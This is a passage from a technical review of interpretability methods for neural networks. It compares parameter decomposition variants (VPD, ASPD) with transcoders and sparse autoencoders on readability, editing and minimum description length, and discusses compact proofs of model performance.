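| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with the local signal, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On Gemma, plain VPD scored exactly at chance. Many of its subcomponents were also nearly redundant. The sets of tokens that activated two of them overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

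These results don't prove that VPD can't scale. Bushnaq and colleagues had tuned the method extensively for their own small model, and Cao and colleagues often saw subcomponents that were active far too frequently, which suggests that the settings didn't suit the larger models. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty didn't fix this. With the local signal and the 0.1 threshold, VPD still scored far below ASPD, but it scored well above chance on both larger models and higher than the transcoder on Gemma. So Cao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that even this version produced no interpretable components there.

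### What ASPD gives up

VPD requires that its parts add up to the original weights and that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. ASPD drops both requirements. To test their effect, Cao and colleagues added each as a penalty to the single-matrix transcoder. On Qwen, the transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the penalty on the sum, and to 0.22 with the penalty for random removal.

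The effect on VPD was less clear. Without the removal penalty, the version with the local signal scored higher on Gemma (0.30 instead of 0.25) but much lower on GPT-2 small (0.28 instead of 0.43). Edits to its parts also affected their targets less precisely. Cao and colleagues still think the removal penalty is valuable, because it discourages feature splitting and should let researchers edit parts independently. They leave combining the penalty with ASPD to future work.

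Without these requirements, ASPD loses most of its protection against the failures that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid. Its parts only have to reproduce a matrix's output on the training text, so they might compute that output differently from the matrix, as a transcoder's latents can. The parts may be pieces of the matrix, but nothing forces the matrix to consist of them. A larger ASPD is also free to split its parts more and more finely.

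Cao and colleagues compare the methods on readability, redundancy and editing. They don't compare the loss increase, so we can't tell from their results whether ASPD leaves a smaller residue than VPD, only that people can read its parts more easily.

They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, the widest use of either method so far. The resulting 442,368 parts contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices. They used these parts to trace much of the known circuit that picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. When they removed one pair of query and key parts, the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating a name largely disappeared. But some parts were too coarse. One responded to any token that followed a name, though the researchers had hoped for parts as specific as "the token after John".

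### Decomposing only what a task needs

Another way to reach larger models is to explain less of them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied stochastic parameter decomposition, VPD's predecessor, to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed just 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences.

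With so little text, a decomposition can easily match the model's output without reflecting how the model works. Christensen and Smith often saw training add a new mechanism to the final layer that produced the right word directly, with nearly everything else marked as unneeded. To counter this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at each training step, so that no invented mechanism could depend on the rest of the decomposition being in place.

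Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out that subcomponents trained on a few sentences can do anything in directions those sentences never use, so removing them may damage the model's behaviour on other text. Their targeted method therefore trains on two streams of data. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove a catch-all component that contains the rest of each matrix, so the subcomponents have to perform the computation without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays on, and training penalises any subcomponent needed there.

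They used this to extract the parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model that process CSS, the language that styles web pages. The extraction took about 7% as much compute as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

The method needs little compute because it leaves everything else in the catch-all, which is an unexplained residue by design. Even for the chosen task, the catch-all may contain something important. When two mechanisms in a model do the same job, training can keep one and discard the other as unnecessary. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that copies a number in two redundant ways, and their method missed many of the parts involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, and note that nobody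 has solved it for full decompositions either.

The choice of text also affects what the parts are. When the chosen text was only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the same two prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition of the same model. Parts that always occur together in the chosen text can merge into one, so a narrow decomposition gives a shorter description but doesn't necessarily find the same parts as the full one.

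### Edits as evidence

If subcomponents are real pieces of a model's computation, changing one should change the model in a predictable way. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the edit that turned emoticons into surprised faces shows that VPD finds "real computational machinery". But ordinary finetuning with only ten examples caused less disturbance than the edit did in the text around the emoticons, though more elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that the method behind it has found real pieces of the model's computation.

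Christensen and Smith's experiments on GPT-2 small show that a successful edit doesn't establish where a model stores a fact. They suppressed subcomponents in the first MLP that responded to "Bryant" or "Woods", which greatly lowered the probability of the right sport and left a set of unrelated facts mostly intact. This suggests that the model stores the facts there, but an earlier method edits the basketball fact most effectively in a different layer. When they removed that layer's entire MLP, the model still predicted basketball.

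Vigouroux and Sharkey made the most convincing edit, in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Python programmers usually import numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents that seemed specific to completing these import statements and swapped the write directions within each pair. As predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, even where it would normally predict "np" or "pd" for some other reason.

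The training did not reward interchangeable parts, and these two pairs were the only ones the researchers tried, so the result is good evidence that these subcomponents read and write what the researchers thought they did. Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

Edits in larger models have been less precise. In Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues removed the parts that contributed most to a chosen SAE feature and measured what share of the resulting change across all features was in that one. With ASPD, the share was 5.3%, so nearly 95% of the change was in other features. That was still 6.7 times the share they got by removing random parts, while VPD did slightly worse than random.

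## Can description length tell progress from added complexity?

Most of the newer methods reduce the residue by adding something, such as more latents, output directions for later layers, a skip matrix or a large network that selects the parts. To tell whether the gain is worth the addition, researchers need to measure both in the same unit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both in bits, and the best explanation is the one with the fewest total bits for the explanation itself and everything it leaves out.

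### The two-part code

Suppose Alice wants to send some data to Bob. In a two-part code, she sends a model of the data and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the data with the model's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) gives the length of the message as

$$L(\text{data}) = \min_{\theta}\,\big[\,L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(\text{data})\,\big]$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model, and $Q_\theta(\text{data})$ is the probability the model gives to the data. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit.

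For an SAE, the model is the dictionary. At each token, Alice also has to name the active latents, give their strengths and correct the remaining error. A dictionary with one latent for every activation leaves no error to correct, but sending it takes as many bits as sending all the activations directly, so the total description length doesn't fall.

Doubling a dictionary adds one bit to the name of each active latent. On Gao and colleagues' curve for GPT-4, growing from 1 million to 16.8 million latents lowers the FVU from 36% to 30% with 32 active. Naming those 32 latents then takes 128 more bits per token. If the error shrinks by the same factor in every direction, correcting it takes about 0.13 fewer bits per dimension. This saves more bits than the longer names add if the activations have more than about 1,000 dimensions, as GPT-4's almost certainly do. Alice must also send nearly 16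 million new directions, though only once. MDL thus penalises growth only when it adds more bits than it saves, so it may not penalise some of the growth in SAEs.

The result also depends on how precisely Alice states the model's numbers. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* points out that this choice affects the trade-off between the two parts. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the simple two-part version "crude" and develops refined versions for practical use.

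### Counting the bits of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to SAEs. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the cost of one token's list of latents is at most about

$$L0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

They compared three ways to send an activation from GPT-2 small, using 7 bits per strength:

| Code | Active parts | Bits per token in the paper |
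|---|---|---|
| An ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 13,993 |

The bottom figure, 13,993 bits, seems to come from multiplying the formula's two terms instead of adding them. The formula gives $7 + 1{,}999 = 2{,}006$ bits. The SAE still has the shortest code, but its margin over the lookup table is much smaller.

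Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two codes lose nothing. If the missing 7% is spread over the dimensions in the same way as the activation, correcting it to the same precision takes about 5.1 bits per dimension, compared with 7 for the raw activation. That adds roughly 3,900 bits, for a total of about 5,300, only 1% less than sending the raw activation. Nearly all of the SAE's apparent saving therefore comes from what it leaves out, although this is a rough estimate because better codes could shorten both messages.

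A short code can also explain nothing. If Bob already has GPT-2, Alice can send him the text at no more than 16 bits per token, and he can compute every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that understanding several latents together takes no more than understanding each one separately. This condition rules out a code that just tells Bob to run the model, but it does not follow from description length.

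To find the best tradeoff between the number of active latents and dictionary size, researchers trained SAEs of various widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. In narrow dictionaries, many latents were active at once, and most of the bits in the description went to recording their strengths. These latents represented small fragments of digits. In very wide dictionaries, few latents were active, but identifying each one took many bits, and the latents looked like memorised digits. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Minimising only the number of active latents (L0) would have favoured the memorised digits.

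Description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Two latents, one per feature, have an L0 of 0.20 and need 0.94 bits per input. A dictionary could instead have one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. This lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together on 9% of inputs, however, the three latents need only 0.60 bits, compared with 0.94 for two. Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so an L0 penalty would encourage it even when it increases description length.

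### Naming whole blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a fuller count to compare SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks. Each block is a group of $b$ directions that switch on together, so a single block can hold a curved feature such as a circle. They count

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The terms are the bits needed to name which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, to specify the coordinates $z$ inside them, to correct the residue $r$ to within a tolerance $\delta$, and to describe the dictionary $D$, with the bits for the dictionary spread over $N$ tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula had no term for the residue.

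Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly in identifying which directions are active. Identifying 90 active directions out of 30,000 takes about 880 bits. If the same directions come in blocks of three, identifying 30 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 290 bits.

Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a vision model. Reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, let more blocks be active or made the blocks larger, so they could identify the best design only by comparing description lengths. When they allowed an error of 20% of the variance, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. They chose the tolerance by degrading the activations until the model did worse at practical tasks. Image classification still worked with 20% of the variance missing, but depth estimation needed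 an error of at most about 10%.

The result supports Bhalla and colleagues' view that single directions can be the wrong units for curved features. But it comes from a vision model, whose concepts may have more dimensions because they are visual, and Fel and colleagues don't repeat the count for a language model.

### Shorter proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding of a model by the length of a proof that the model performs well. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to prove this without running it on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

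Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny attention-only models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to attend about 3.4 times as much to a number for each increase of one in its value, and to copy the number they attended to. The researchers used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The models' true accuracy averaged 99.92%. The length of each proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in its program.

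| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the model's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the account of attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The right-hand column shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely. Proofs that used more understanding of the model were shorter but gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation was not fully faithful to the model. Among proofs of a similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

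The residue weakens a proof because the proof must allow for the worst case of anything unexplained. Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices in the attention calculation with rank-one matrices. Each approximation had a small error, and the true combined error was small too. But without knowing why the errors didn't add up, they had to assume the most damaging combination, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full matrices, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors stay small.

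If they are right, this is a more precise version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. Each small error may be easy to describe, but there may be no short explanation for why thousands of them cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest that arguments about the typical case could replace strict proofs. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues want their adversary to ignore chance interference.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose latents describe the activations of several layers at once. The paper shows how to turn one into a bound on a model's error. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

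$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can amplify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024. For whole models, the resulting bounds are still too loose to guarantee anything, although the method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers.

Part of $\tau_l$ comes from latents that feed into the same neuron, where their effects don't simply add up. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest latent at each neuron supplied 30% of the total input from latents. A training penalty on the rest raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full dictionary, compared with 10% without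 a penalty. These results are for the second layer, and reconstructions in the last layer were poor even with every latent. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers can train a dictionary to have simpler interactions and measure the resulting drop in accuracy.

### Bits in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition has relied on description length from the start. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* derives its requirement for few and simple parts from the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Bushnaq and colleagues use description length in two more specific ways.

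One is to justify the penalty on subcomponents that are in use often. Suppose the model needs a subcomponent at $s$ token positions, and we store each of its numbers with $b$ bits. Rounding shifts the subcomponent by an amount proportional to $2^{-b}$. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that this does damage proportional to the $n$th power of the shift wherever the model needs the subcomponent, and no damage elsewhere. To keep the total damage below a limit $\epsilon$, we need

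$$s\,a\,2^{-nb} < \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b > \tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}$$

where $a$ is a constant. If $n$ is 2, as it is for KL divergence when the errors are small, a subcomponent that the model needs four times as often requires one more bit per number. Adding up the bits over every use gives a term proportional to $\sum_c s_c \log_2 s_c$, which is close to the frequency penalty in VPD's training.

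The derivation explains why the penalty should grow slightly faster than the frequency, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error. The assumption of no damage elsewhere holds only approximately, since the supposedly unneeded subcomponents do affect VPD's loss.

The other use is to group subcomponents into larger components. With $k$ groups, where group $i$ is in use at $s_i$ positions and contains $r_i$ rank-one pieces, they minimise

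$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

The $\log_2 k$ term is the number of bits needed to name a group to someone who already has the whole dictionary. The $\alpha\, r_i$ term is the number of bits needed to send the group's contents to someone who wants to understand only one prediction. Merging two groups leaves fewer names to send, but the contents of both must then be sent whenever either is in use.

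The setting $\alpha$ decides how much the contents matter. Take two subcomponents that are in use equally often, and let $q$ be the share of one's uses at which the other is also in use. Merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With about 10,000 groups, a pair that overlaps half the time should merge if $\alpha$ is below 6.6, and a pair that overlaps 90% of the time should merge if $\alpha$ is below 60. The principle doesn't determine which $\alpha$ is right, so it can't determine how many components the model has. The description length also has no term for error, and it leaves out the dictionary on the grounds that the dictionary's length becomes negligible over a large dataset.

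### What 205 parts cost

VPD's figures show how hard it is to get a single total. At a typical position, 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents are in use. Sending each one's index separately takes

$$205 \times \log_2 9{,}972 \approx 2{,}700 \text{ bits}$$

The order doesn't matter, so it is cheaper to send the whole set at once:

$$\log_2 \binom{9{,}972}{205} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ bits}$$

With only these subcomponents, the model's loss rises by 0.23 nats, or 0.33 bits per token. The 1,440 bits describe which parts of the model are in use, while the 0.33 bits are the extra bits needed to encode the next token of the text with a slightly worse predictor. Adding them therefore does not give the length of a single description. If the aim were to send the text, the best explanation would have no parts, because naming a token outright takes at most 15.6 bits, far fewer than 1,440. The 0.33 bits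 would also not be enough to restore the original model's predictions, since they only measure how much less probable the actual next token became.

Ayonrinde et al. and Fel et al. fix how much error they allow and then compare description lengths, which avoids adding unlike quantities. That helps, but the list of which subcomponents are in use isn't a sufficient measure of length. If all 9,972 are in use at every position, there is nothing to choose, so the list takes zero bits. The loss increase also falls to 0.01, so using every subcomponent is the better explanation by these two measures.

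The description length also has to include the contents of the parts, which take far more bits than the list. At 8 bits per number, the 205 subcomponents take between 2.5 and 6.3 million bits, compared with at least 120 million for all the live subcomponents.

Alice sends the dictionary only once for a whole dataset, so the number of bits it adds per token depends on how much text it covers. A dictionary of 120 million bits adds about 240,000 bits per token if it covers one text of 512 tokens, but less than a hundredth of a bit per token if it covers the 13 billion tokens of VPD's training. A method with an enormous dictionary can therefore appear to need a great many extra bits per token or almost none, depending on the amount of text.

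The network that computes the causal importances is also missing from the count. Its roughly 540 million weights would take about 4.3 billion bits, as many as the lists for 3 million tokens. For any longer dataset, sending Bob this network would take fewer bits than sending the lists, though he would also need the original model's activations to run it. Choosing the shortest description would then mean choosing an opaque network over a readable list of parts. The count also leaves out the embedding matrix, which VPD doesn't decompose, and any description of how the subcomponents interact.

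### A short list of parts is not a short computation

The missing interactions lead to the main objection, which Bushnaq and colleagues raise themselves. They want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, but VPD minimises the description length of the weights in use, which they call "merely a proxy measure". SAEs have a similar limitation, because they shorten the description of activations.

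A description can be short and still leave the reader to work out how the model behaves. Suppose ten active subcomponents each feed a separate neuron in one model, and all ten feed the same neuron in another. The list of parts is equally long in both. In the first model, a reader can study the ten effects one at a time. In the second, each subcomponent's effect can depend on which of the other nine are present, which gives 512 cases. The rule "add the inputs and apply the neuron's function" covers all of them in one sentence, but the original network also has a short description in this sense, because its code is short once you have the weights.

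The interaction measure from the crosscoder paper could account for part of the missing description length, since it measures how much latents interfere at each neuron. But it assumes that one latent dominates each neuron, and the paper leaves other ways of dividing up the input to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues say the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They use a rank limit and a frequency penalty as stand-ins, which they say may not be the best choices.

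Bit counts can rank SAEs of different widths fairly well if the SAEs share a code and a tolerance for error, but a ranking of an SAE against a parameter decomposition would depend mostly on which code the researchers chose. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there is a universal two-part code whose shortest message is longer than any other code's by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. However, that constant can be larger than the difference between two explanations of the same model.
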